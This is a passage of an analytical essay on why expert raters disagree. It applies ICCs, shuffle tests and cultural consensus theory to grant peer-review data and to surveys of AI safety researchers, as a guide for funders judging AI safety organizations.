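A share of variation can't be negative. An estimate below zero means that the averages differ by less than they typically would if the raters had scored at random. The two-way versions give −0.14 and −0.11, so allowing for differences in the raters' generosity doesn't help. A funder who knew only these figures would probably conclude that the six raters had no idea what they were doing, even though raters within each camp agree perfectly.

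Spearman–Brown does no better here, since applying it to −0.09 and six raters gives a meaningless reliability of −1. If the funder replaced all six people with another three from each camp who scored the same way, the averages would again be 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. If the funder instead recruited six people from camp A, the averages would be 6, 5, 2, 3 and 5. The repeatability of the average depends on how the funder recruits raters, which the formula doesn't take into account.

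The last column shows one result of randomly shuffling each organization's six scores among the six raters. Each organization keeps the same six scores, so its average and spread don't change, and neither does the one-way ICC. But the camps are gone, and no two raters now agree on everything. Anyone who sees only these summary figures can't tell the two panels apart, so low agreement alone can't show why raters disagree. The record of which rater gave which score could, but a funder who keeps only the summary figures loses it.

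### Comparing the real table with shuffled ones

The analyst can use the same shuffle to look for camps. She chooses a number that would be large if some raters shared a pattern, such as the spread of the correlations between pairs of raters. She calculates it for the real table and for a thousand shuffled tables, then counts how often a shuffled table's value is at least as large as the real one's. She should first subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, because steady differences in generosity can also make a real table look more orderly than its shuffles.

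In the six-rater example she can work out the answer by hand. Organizations 1 to 4 each split the raters into three who gave the higher score and three who gave the lower one. Six people can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. The chance that organizations 2, 3 and 4 would all split them into the same two groups as organization 1 is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand.

Such a result would show that some raters share a pattern, but not why. A shared misreading of the question would produce the same result. The test also misses taste unique to one rater, because it relies on similarities between raters.

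Single correlations can mislead when there are few organizations. In the shuffled column, raters 2 and 6 correlate at 0.84 by chance, which could be mistaken for a shared worldview.

### Agreement within camps, between camps and over time

If the funder knows who belongs to which camp, and has asked the same people to score the organizations again some weeks later, three average correlations are enough to split up the pattern noise. Let *m*, *c*, *s* and *o* now stand for each term's share of the variation that remains after removing generosity, so that they add up to 1. With two camps,

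$$r_{\text{same rater, two occasions}} = m + c + s,$$
$$r_{\text{two raters, same camp}} = m + c,$$
$$r_{\text{two raters, different camps}} = m - c.$$

The camp share has a minus sign in the last line because the two camps depart from the midpoint by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose the three correlations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Occasion noise is 1 − 0.8, or 20% of the variation, and personal taste is 0.8 − 0.5, or 30%. The camp effect is half the gap between 0.5 and 0.1, or 20%, and merit is the remaining 30%. In the six-rater table, raters in the same camp correlate at 1 and raters in different camps at −0.85. Half that gap is 0.93, which matches the 93% camp share found earlier.

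Without the repeated ratings, the funder could still estimate the camp effect but couldn't separate taste from occasion noise. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, 2018) fitted nearly the same equation to Americans' answers to 13 policy questions, which 1,137 people answered in January 2014 and 513 of them answered again in late February. People's positions on a single ideological scale accounted for 14% of the variation, stable opinions that a person's other answers couldn't predict for 42%, and instability for 45%. When the researchers used only the first round, their estimate for ideology hardly changed, but they could no longer distinguish those stable opinions from instability.

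When they left stable personal opinions out of the model, ideology's share rose from 14% to 18%, because some personal opinion got counted as ideology. When they allowed a second ideological scale, ideology's share rose to 24%. A funder who looks only for a split between optimists and pessimists about alignment could similarly mistake a second worldview for taste if raters also divided over, say, whether governments can be persuaded to act.

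On the questions that both groups answered, ideology explained 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among ordinary citizens. AI safety experts may be more like the legislators, since they also think about the questions they are asked as part of their job. But parties keep legislators' positions in line, and answering a policy question differs from rating an organization. The method carries over to safety ratings, but I see little reason to expect similar percentages.

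Two rounds can't distinguish instability from a real change of mind, as Lauderdale and colleagues acknowledge, but a third round would help. Raters' first and third scores should agree about as well as their first and second if they are merely inconsistent, but less well if their opinions are drifting. The political survey probably also understated instability, because those who answered the second round knew slightly more about politics than those who dropped out, and better-informed people gave steadier answers. Similarly, experts who agree to rate the same twenty organizations twice may be steadier than those who refuse.

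### Whether crux answers predict the ratings

To find out whether a split in the ratings comes from differing worldviews, a funder should ask the raters what they believe before showing them the list of organizations. Raters asked afterwards may report beliefs that justify the scores they have just given.

In the earlier example of Organizations P and T, a rater who accepted the payoffs and had confidence *p* that prosaic methods would suffice would score P higher than T by 14*p* − 5 points. Real raters won't share one set of payoffs, but if the crux matters, P's lead should still tend to rise with *p*. Testing for this trend uses the raters' actual probabilities, so nobody has to sort the raters into camps first.

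If the funder sorts them, it can test whether people who gave the same crux answer also give more similar ratings. Researchers in other fields use known traits to run this kind of test. *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy* asked 45 people in a Brazilian fishing community which fish were most alike, then tested whether gender and occupation predicted how similar their answers were. The test, called PERMANOVA, compares the real groups with groups formed by shuffling the labels.

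Small panels seriously limit our ability to tell whether beliefs about alignment explain a split between raters. Even if the six raters' crux answers matched the two camps perfectly, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. The one-in-a-thousand odds calculated earlier were for these raters dividing along the same line four times by chance, and are not evidence that beliefs about alignment explain the line. The probability of a chance match falls to one in 35 with eight evenly split raters and one in 126 with ten.

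If raters' answers about a crux don't predict their ratings, the funder may have asked about the wrong crux, or the raters may disagree about payoffs. The beliefs may not cause the ratings even when the answers predict them. Admiration for a group of theorists, for example, could lead a rater both to adopt their views on alignment and to rate their work highly.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have long had to decide what to make of informants who disagree when nobody has an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to work out who knows most from the pattern of agreement alone. Suppose each informant knows a fraction *D* of the answers and guesses the rest. After a correction for lucky matches, the agreement between informants *i* and *j* should then be

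$$M^{*}_{ij} = D_i D_j.$$

Three or more informants provide enough pairs to solve for everyone's *D*, called competence in the theory. The analyst can then infer the answers by giving more weight to the informants who know more.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Two of the students gave the same answer on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Guessing alone would produce 50% agreement, so their agreement corrected for guessing is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. The two students' estimated competences were 0.90 and 0.76, which multiply to 0.68, close to the corrected figure. Across all 41 students, competence estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with competence marked from the key. Answers from just four students were enough to infer 37 of the 40 correct answers, even though the researchers had deliberately included two who knew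 little.

The method assumes that there is one answer key for everybody, that the informants answer independently, and that each informant is equally competent on every question. Two camps with opposed worldviews violate the first assumption. The theory's test for this is a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that could explain all the correlations between people. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much it explains, and each person has a loading on each pattern, which measures how closely he or she follows it. If there is only one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone's loading on the first pattern should be positive. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

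Many later researchers have used a threshold of three to one. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* applied both this threshold and the check for positive loadings to the answers of 135 birth attendants and lay women. The check on loadings is essential for a panel with camps. In the six-rater table, three raters have positive loadings and three have negative ones, because the dominant pattern is the dispute between the two camps. A funder who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the panel had a very strong consensus, since the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 5.56 and 0.44, a ratio of 12.5 to one.

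A funder could also copy the procedure in *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, which analysed the whole sample and then urban and rural respondents separately. With safety ratings, the funder would test the whole panel for a single consensus, then test each side of a crux separately. The Kiribati study also counted competence estimates that fell outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Negative estimates are a sign that the panel may not have a single answer key.

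Using competence scores without these checks could do real harm. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* describes using them to drop participants who depart too far from the consensus, but only after looking for subgroups. If a funder skipped that step with five raters from camp A and one from camp B, it would drop the only rater who could explain the other worldview. Weighting poses a milder form of the same danger. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes a version of the theory for ordinal survey answers that gives more weight to people who agree more with the group. On a mixed panel, that would pull the result towards the larger camp.

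Newer models can allow for several answer keys. The one in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* handles continuous ratings and can estimate a separate consensus for each group, but it can't show which consensus is correct. Even among the 41 students, who shared an answer key, the method got one question wrong because most of them thought an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*.

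### Where the tests break down

Funders rarely have a complete table, because they usually send each application to people who know the subject, as all four funders studied by Hesselberg and colleagues did. Suppose only camp A rates organizations 1 and 2, only camp B rates organizations 3 and 4, and everyone rates organization 5. The averages become 6, 5, 6, 5 and 5, and the ICC is 1 because everyone who rates the same organization gives it the same score. The camps still disagree as much as before, but the table no longer shows it.

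Correlations between raters are unreliable when the list of organizations is short, even if every rater scores every organization. If two raters' scores are unrelated, the correlation between them has a standard error of about 0.5 with five organizations, 0.23 with twenty and 0.19 with thirty. Averaging over many pairs of raters helps less than the number of pairs suggests, because each rater appears in several pairs.

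Analysts who search for camps can also find ones that don't exist. A clustering program set to find two groups will always return two, even from random numbers. There are 31 ways to split six people into two groups of any size, and 2,047 ways to split twelve. The best-looking of 2,047 splits will probably look convincing even if it reflects only noise. If the analyst then tests that split on the same ratings that suggested it, she will almost certainly find that people agree more within groups than between them.

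She can avoid this by using half the organizations to find the camps and the other half to test them. If she uses shuffled tables instead, she has to repeat the whole search for camps in each one. Better still, she can use crux answers to fix the groups before anyone has seen a rating.

### The smallest useful study

In principle, a funder could separate every term in the sum with sixteen ratings, if two raters from each of two camps scored two organizations on two occasions. A smaller table would merge some of the terms. The funder can't separate merit from the camp effect with only one camp, or the camp effect from personal taste with only one rater per camp. It can't separate taste from generosity with only one organization, or taste from occasion noise with only one occasion.

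Estimates from sixteen ratings would be nearly worthless, though. A study useful to a funder might have eight raters, four on each side of a crux, score the same twenty organizations. A month or two later, each rater would rescore ten of them, chosen at random. That makes 240 ratings, or about fifteen hours per rater at half an hour each.

Before seeing the list of organizations, the raters would give probabilities for several cruxes. They would then all answer the same question about each organization, such as how much good the next $100,000 would do, without discussing it. In the second round, they would also report anything they had learned about each organization since the first, so that the analyst could set aside scores that new information might have changed.

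If all the theoretical groups on the funder's list were small and all the empirical ones large, a rater's preference for small groups would look like a belief that alignment needs new theory. The funder should therefore include some large theoretical groups and some small empirical ones, as well as a few organizations that both camps ought to like.

With this design, the estimate of occasion noise would rest on 80 repeated scores and have a standard error of about a sixth of its value. The estimate of the camp effect would rest on differences between the camps over only twenty organizations, so its standard error would be at least a third of its value. A funder with money left over should therefore add organizations before repeat ratings. It should also write down, before the scores come in, which organizations each camp is expected to favour. The probability that eight raters would fall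 by chance into the right two groups, with each group on the predicted side, is one in 70.

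## Why reviewers disagree in science funding

Science funders often ask several experts to score the same application, and their records contain far more judgments than anyone has collected about AI safety organizations. Reviewers of a grant application usually work in the same discipline, so a funder might expect their disagreement to be mostly random error. Researchers have measured this disagreement many times but know much less about its cause.

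### Agreement in funders' records

In a large Norwegian study, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and analysed 89,284 of them, after dropping incomplete records and applications with too few comparable reviews. Reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 7. Depending on the funder, the ICC was 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score but only 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer's score. Less than a third of the variation in individual scores therefore came from differences between the applications.

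Earlier studies found much the same. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-reviewer ICCs of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. However, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes the American figures as ICCs of average ratings. If that is right, individual reviewers there agreed even less.

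The Marie Curie Actions, an EU programme that pays for researchers to train and to move between countries, look like an exception. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) examined 24,897 proposals, each scored out of 100 by three reviewers working separately. For the median proposal, the reviewers' scores were on average 5.4 points from their mean. The ICC was 0.67, and Pina and colleagues concluded that agreement was high.

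The paper doesn't state whether the 0.67 applies to one reviewer or to the average of three, but its other results suggest the average. Two reviewers' scores for a proposal on the same criterion, such as scientific quality or impact, correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. If all the criteria count equally, the correlations in the paper imply that two reviewers' overall scores correlated at about 0.39. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.66 for three reviewers, almost exactly the published figure. A single Marie Curie reviewer was therefore probably only slightly more reliable than the best reviewers elsewhere.

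Each reviewer's own scores on different criteria correlated much more strongly, at 0.56 to 0.74. Pina and colleagues think reviewers formed an overall opinion of a proposal and then marked the criteria to match. A funder that asks one expert for five scores may therefore learn only that expert's overall opinion.

### What the Norwegian model measured

Hesselberg and colleagues also tried to work out where the disagreement came from. For each review, they measured the distance between the reviewer's score and the average score for that application. If three reviewers gave 4, 5 and 6, their distances would be 1, 0 and 1. In their model of how these distances varied, stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation, differences between applications for 24.1%, and differences between funders for 17.0%. Almost all of the funder share came from one small charity, the Kavli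 Trust, which had only twelve reviewers. The model couldn't attribute 55.2% of the variation to any of these.

This model can't detect camps, so the 3.1% doesn't show that reviewers' own beliefs hardly matter. In the six-rater table in the previous section, the two camps differed from each organization's average by equal amounts in opposite directions. Without the signs, every rater's distances are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so raters account for none of the variation in disagreement and organizations account for all of it. An analyst using the Norwegian method would probably decide that some organizations were harder to judge than others, and would miss the two camps. The shuffled version of the table, which has no camps, gives the same result.

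The application share is also hard to interpret because some of it would appear even if every reviewer's errors were random. When an application has two reviewers, both are always the same distance from their average, so all the variation in distance is between applications. With random errors that follow a bell curve, about 22% of the variation would seem to come from the applications if each had three reviewers, and about 10% if each had four. Applications in the main Norwegian analysis had an average of 3.6 reviews. This effect could therefore explain a good part of the 24.1% that Hesselberg and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in particular applications.

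The residual probably contains both occasion noise and reviewers' stable tastes. The funders could have separated the two only by asking the same reviewers to score some applications again.

The evidence about reviewers' generosity is better. When the researchers adjusted the scores for each reviewer's leniency or severity, average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Severity mattered far more in the post-publication ratings that Ward and colleagues studied. The importance of level noise, meaning differences in reviewers' average severity, therefore depends on who is rating and how.

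Before analysing the records, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025) published their predictions, including that specialists would agree more than members of general panels. *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review* found that specialists disagreed more, by about 15% of the overall average. This suggests that disagreement isn't only due to ignorance or carelessness, which using specialists should have reduced. Specialists may notice more points on which informed people can reasonably differ, although they may also have received the most complex applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for assessing an application in depth disagreed slightly less than ordinary panel members.

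### How similar applications lower the ICC

As the previous section mentioned, the ICC can be low simply because the items are about equally good, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. The four Norwegian funders show how large it can be:

| Funder | Standard deviation of all scores | Average distance from an application's mean | Single-reviewer ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
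| Research Council of Norway | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The Kavli Trust's reviewers were almost twice as far apart as Foundation Dam's, yet their ICC was higher. At Dam, the total variance was 0.84², or about 0.71. Applications accounted for 18% of that, or 0.13, which leaves 0.58 for everything else. At Kavli, applications accounted for 0.70. If Dam's reviewers had been just as noisy but had judged applications as varied as Kavli's, the ICC would have been

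$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.58} \approx 0.55,$$

three times its actual value. The calculation assumes that Kavli's applications really did vary more in quality. Part of the contrast may simply be that Kavli's reviewers used more of the scale.

Funders often reduce agreement among experts by screening out weak applications before the experts see them. The experts would mostly have agreed that those applications were weak, so they agree much less on the remaining shortlist, even though their judgment is no worse.

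### Giving many reviewers the same applications

A funder's records depend on which reviewers it happened to choose for each application. Researchers can reduce this problem by sending the same applications to many reviewers. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists each review three of 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, and each proposal received about 26 reviews.

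Unlike the Norwegian researchers, Forscher and colleagues modelled the scores directly. They found very few consistent differences between proposals and some between reviewers. Most of the variation came from neither source, so it could have been occasion noise, stable taste or a shared worldview. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these figures imply a single-reviewer ICC of about 0.08, so reaching the conventional standard of 0.75 would take about 36 reviewers.

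Other researchers have recommended far fewer reviewers. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation in which the ideal number was four. The right number for a funder depends on how reliable the average score has to be and how varied the applications are.

NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals, so range restriction may have lowered the ICC. But NIH's panels had seen large differences between them. The half that NIH funded on first submission averaged 1.9 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). NIH initially rejected the other half, and those that received scores averaged 3.9. The experiment's reviewers read the original, rejected versions of these proposals. If the two-point gap had reflected a difference in quality that any competent reviewer could see, the new reviewers should have found it easily. Some of the gap was presumably luck,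 since the original panels would have been noisy too.

Reviewers agreed most about the applicants. With three reviewers, the reliability of the investigator score was 0.29 or 0.35, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may simply have counted past grants and publications. They point out that this shortcut can be reliable without being a good guide to the quality of the work.

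Another experiment used panels that followed the NIH process. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) studied the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to a common set of 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion had brought each panel closer to a common view, but agreement between panels was no better than chance, so one panel's consensus gave an applicant little reason to expect the same verdict from another.

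The written critiques suggest that the reviewers weren't scoring at random. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier said that each reviewer was very consistent in how their scores related to the strengths and weaknesses they listed. Reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. For three weaknesses, one reviewer might mark an application down by one point and another by three. If so, some of the disagreement came from how reviewers used the scale, which a funder could try to fix. But the lists may not explain the scores, because a reviewer who has already decided on a poor score can look for enough weaknesses to justify it.

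Low agreement matters most when it changes who gets funded. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH applications that found reviewers' biases influenced up to a quarter of the funding decisions.

Machine learning researchers have tested their own decisions more directly. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the conference now called NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected most papers, and weak papers are easy to agree on, but each also rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and running the process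 a second time would again have changed about half of the accepted papers.

Using two committees is a good way to measure how much a decision depends on luck, but it can't show what kind of luck. The committees might disagree because their members were careless, or because one happened to include more people who admire theory.

### What feedback and training can change

If reviewers disagree because some are generous and others severe, telling them so should reduce the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 42 Foundation Dam reviewers. One group received two individual reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's. The second report arrived while they could still change their scores. The other group received one report showing only the number of proposals the committee had rated and the distribution of its scores.

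On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 points to 1.9 in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the second. Chance could easily have produced the difference between these two changes. Across the programme, the ICC for an average of three reviews rose from 0.33 to 0.43, but because both groups improved, the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to the individual reports.

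The trial was small, the groups reviewed different proposals, and even the general report might have helped people calibrate their scores. Still, we would expect this result if differences in generosity were only a small part of the problem. A reviewer who learns that her average score is a point above everyone else's can lower all her scores by a point, but this doesn't tell her why a colleague admired the proposal she disliked.

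Hesselberg and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who took a short online course had an ICC of 0.89, against 0.61 for people who received only written information. However, participants had to match descriptions to the correct values on the scale, not review proposals. Training can evidently teach people what the scores mean, but it may not help them agree on which score a particular proposal deserves.

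### Reviewers who work close to the subject

Reviewers may also differ in how much they know about a proposal's subject. In an experiment described in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to biomedical proposals without revealing the applicants' identities. They measured the intellectual distance between a reviewer and a proposal by comparing the subject keywords associated with each. Reviewers whose work was closer to the proposal gave it harsher scores.

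Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, which counts against the idea that they mainly promote their own school of thought. Boudreau and colleagues also doubted that reviewers were trying to hold back competitors, because scores fell steadily as proposals got closer and didn't drop sharply only for the closest work. They proposed that experts take in more information from a proposal and so find more of its faults.

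Gallo and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary reviews, where reviewers knew who the applicants were. Across 1,450 reviews of 725 applications, reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly tended to score more harshly. Seniority affected this relationship. Nearly all the reviewers had considerable expertise, so the study couldn't show how complete outsiders would have scored.

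Li found an apparently opposite effect at NIH, where applicants were more likely to be funded if members of the review committee had cited their work. The two findings may be compatible, because a citation may reflect respect or a professional connection rather than work on the same subject. Li also studied the decisions committees made after discussion, while Boudreau and colleagues studied individual scores.

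On a panel with two worldviews, a theorist may believe that alignment needs new theory and also be the rater best able to spot flaws in a theoretical proposal. If her belief adds two points to a theoretical group's score and her closer reading takes two off, she'll seem to have no preference for theory. The funder would need to ask her about the agenda's value separately from the quality of the group's work.

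### Differences over what makes good research

Reviewers can know the same facts and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose one application scores 9 for originality and 5 for methods, while another scores 5 for originality and 9 for methods. A reviewer who counts originality twice as much as methods gives them 7.7 and 6.3 overall, while a reviewer with the opposite weighting gives them 6.3 and 7.7. Neither reviewer is being careless, and both would give the same scores next month.

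Grant reviewers report giving priority to different criteria. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) interviewed 65 reviewers of French hospital research for *Peer Review of Grant Applications*. Of the 34 who considered some criteria particularly important, 12 put originality first, 10 methodology and 4 feasibility. Another 12 reviewers said every criterion mattered. Most reviewers completed the official checklist only at the end, to support an opinion they had already formed. These interview answers are weaker evidence than the reviewers' scores would be, since people can misdescribe their own priorities.

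The philosopher Carole Lee defended peer review in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) by drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists can share values but interpret and apply them differently. Two competent reviewers may therefore disagree without either being wrong. Lee argued that researchers need to find out how much disagreement is of this kind before they treat low agreement as proof that peer review is failing.

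In their report on the feedback trial, Hesselberg and colleagues quote Reinhart, who considers disagreement desirable when it comes from different points of view, and Bailar, who says grant managers should choose reviewers with complementary expertise. A statistician and a clinician on the same panel, for example, may be most useful when they notice different things.

In their 2026 paper, Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is healthy but argue that it can still make decisions unstable. If replacing the reviewers would probably reverse a decision, the applicant's success depends on who read the application. They compare this to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3°C when taken moments apart, which nobody would trust even if there were a good reason for the difference.

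This reply is strong when reviewers have different priorities and chance decides which of them read an application. In the six-rater table, camp A gives organization 1 a 6 and camp B gives it a 2. If the funder picks two of the six raters at random, the average will be 6 one time in five, 2 one time in five, and 4 otherwise. If the funder picks one rater from each camp, the average will always be 4, though neither camp may believe that score. The raters disagree just as much, but the outcome no longer depends on which of them read the application. Lee's defence and the reply are therefore compatible. Legitimate disagreement need not make a decision arbitrary, but it will if the funder leaves the mix of views to chance.

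If reviewers disagree partly because they have different views of what makes good research, they should disagree more in disciplines with rival schools of thought. Some evidence suggests they do. In the Marie Curie data, at least one reviewer clearly disagreed with the others on 22% of proposals in economics, social sciences and the humanities, but on only about 10% in physics. The Norwegian researchers also found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and natural sciences.

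However, the Austrian Science Fund study found the highest reliability in the humanities. Range restriction may explain this, because that study used ICCs, which can be high when the quality of applications varies a lot, while the other two measured the distance between scores. Even if disagreement is greater in the humanities, the cause might be vaguer criteria rather than opposed schools of thought. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask reviewers about their theoretical commitments before scoring, which none of these studies did.

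### From grant applications to AI safety organizations

AI safety funders can use grant review as a baseline. Most of the single-reviewer ICCs reported here fall between about 0.1 and 0.4, even though nobody deliberately assembled panels with opposed worldviews. An ICC of 0.2 for a panel of AI safety experts would therefore be ordinary, and wouldn't be evidence of a deep split in the field or of unusual incompetence among the experts.

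The contribution of worldviews is harder to estimate. A reviewer of a virology grant may dislike the methods but rarely doubts that virology is worth doing. AI safety raters sometimes doubt that whole agendas are worth pursuing, and some believe that work on current models does harm by making AI more capable. Grant panels confined to one specialism seldom had to judge such questions, so a small worldview effect among their reviewers would be weak evidence about its size in AI safety. Reviewers in the NeurIPS experiments worked in a closely related field, but they judged finished papers and didn't have to decide which line of research would matter if AI became far more capable than people.

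Reviewers also score applications, while safety funders often judge whole organizations, including their staff, reputation and past work. Raters may agree more about organizations than about applications, as the NIH reviewers did about investigators. But this agreement could be misleading if everyone relies on the same visible signs of success, such as the number of published papers. Experts might also agree that a group does excellent work but disagree completely about whether anyone should fund it.

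AI safety funders also choose from a much smaller pool of experts than a research council, which can draw on thousands of reviewers, most of whom have never met. Raters in AI safety often know each other and the people they are rating. Friends may give similar scores because they have already discussed an organization, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

One of the Norwegian data sets might be good enough to look for camps. The Kavli Trust's twelve reviewers assessed 297 applications, with about 4.5 reviews for each. Two reviewers had about 35 applications in common on average, so if their scores were unrelated, the correlation between them would have a standard error of about 0.17. An analyst could apply the shuffle test from the previous section. But some pairs will have shared far fewer than 35 applications. The trust also matched reviewers to subjects, so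 any groups might reflect expertise rather than belief.

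## What surveys of AI safety researchers show

Surveys of AI safety researchers ask what they believe about the future of their field, which grant reviewers rarely have to tell a funder. The surveys have collected ratings of research topics, types of employee, policy goals and general statements about AI, but not of named organizations. A funder can use the results to judge how far apart researchers' views are and whether their opinions on different questions tend to go together. A funder can learn very little from them about occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to another, because most surveys questioned each person only once.

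### Research areas that divided their raters

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security for *Expert Survey* (2025). They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in them, to rate the areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An area's "importance" was how strongly they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Its "tractability" was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

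Raters agreed far more about some areas than others. Nine people rated the importance of oversight of LLM agents (automated tools that track what language models do when they act on their own), and their ratings had a variance of 0.50. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability in which researchers look inside a network for the parts that represent particular concepts and the connections between them. Their ratings had a variance of 2.95. The maximum for seven raters is about 4.57, when three answer 1 and four answer 5.

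The paper gives only averages and variances, but with so few raters these are enough to reconstruct the ratings almost completely. Agent oversight must have received seven 5s, a 4 and a 3. Feature and circuit analysis must have received either 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, so none of its raters gave the neutral answer of 3.

The most divided area overall was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures". Eight or nine of its twelve raters agreed that it was important, the rest disagreed, and again nobody was neutral. On tractability, five of the twelve strongly agreed that $10 million would bring measurable progress and three strongly disagreed.

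These ratings look split between two camps, but missing answers or chance could also have produced that pattern. Respondents could answer "I don't know" or skip an area, so people without a firm opinion may not have rated it. If seven people picked their answers at random, the variance would reach 2.95 or more about one time in eight. O'Brien and colleagues had 76 areas with enough ratings to compare, so some would have looked badly split by chance.

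The scale's upper limit of 5 also restricts how much the ratings for agent oversight could vary. They averaged 4.67, and nine ratings with that average can't have a variance above 1.0, so their low variance is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. All five areas that the paper lists as having the strongest consensus are among its fifteen highest-ranked, so the limit may explain some of that consensus too.

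A comparison within interpretability is more informative. Eight people rated the importance of validating and applying interpretability methods, and their ratings must have been four 5s, three 4s and a 3. Judging by the numbers of raters, they were probably mostly the same people who split over features and circuits. If so, a few harsh raters can't explain the split, because they would have given validation low marks too. This suggests pattern noise rather than level noise, but it doesn't show whether the pattern came from a shared belief, personal taste or the raters' mood that day.

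### Why O'Brien's ratings can't reveal camps

To find camps, an analyst needs many people to rate the same things. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only the categories they knew well. This was sensible for a survey of expert opinion on each area, but respondents rated only about ten areas each, which left about 90% of the table empty. Judging by the number of raters per area, two respondents had on average only about 1.3 areas in common, too few to calculate a correlation.

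Raters overlapped more within a single category, but still only a little. Even if two people both rated seven interpretability areas, the correlation between their ratings would have a standard error of about 0.4. So even if the paper had included every individual rating, the survey couldn't reliably test whether the people who doubted feature and circuit analysis shared a wider outlook.

Letting people choose their own categories may also have hidden disagreement. A researcher who thinks interpretability is a dead end probably wouldn't choose to rate it, so most of its raters would be people who already thought it worth studying. The effect is the same as when a funder sends organizations 1 and 2 only to camp A. However, respondents didn't always rate their chosen categories highly. Three people rated double descent, a topic in machine learning theory, and gave it an average importance of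 only 2. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

A funder can learn even less about theory from the ranking. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th out of 76, with averages of 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. A rater who is sure that alignment needs new theory might still doubt that theorists could show measurable progress within two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term research. So the low rank isn't evidence that people who favour prosaic methods outnumbered those who favour theory.

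Each area's rank depends on its "promise", which is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. This can hide disagreement among raters. Feature and circuit analysis looks mediocre, ranking 60th with a score of 10.86, but at least four of its seven raters thought it important. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, based on three importance ratings of 5. If a fourth person had given it a neutral 3, it would have fallen to joint fourth.

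### Whether beliefs come in bundles

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with the same nine statements on a five-point scale.

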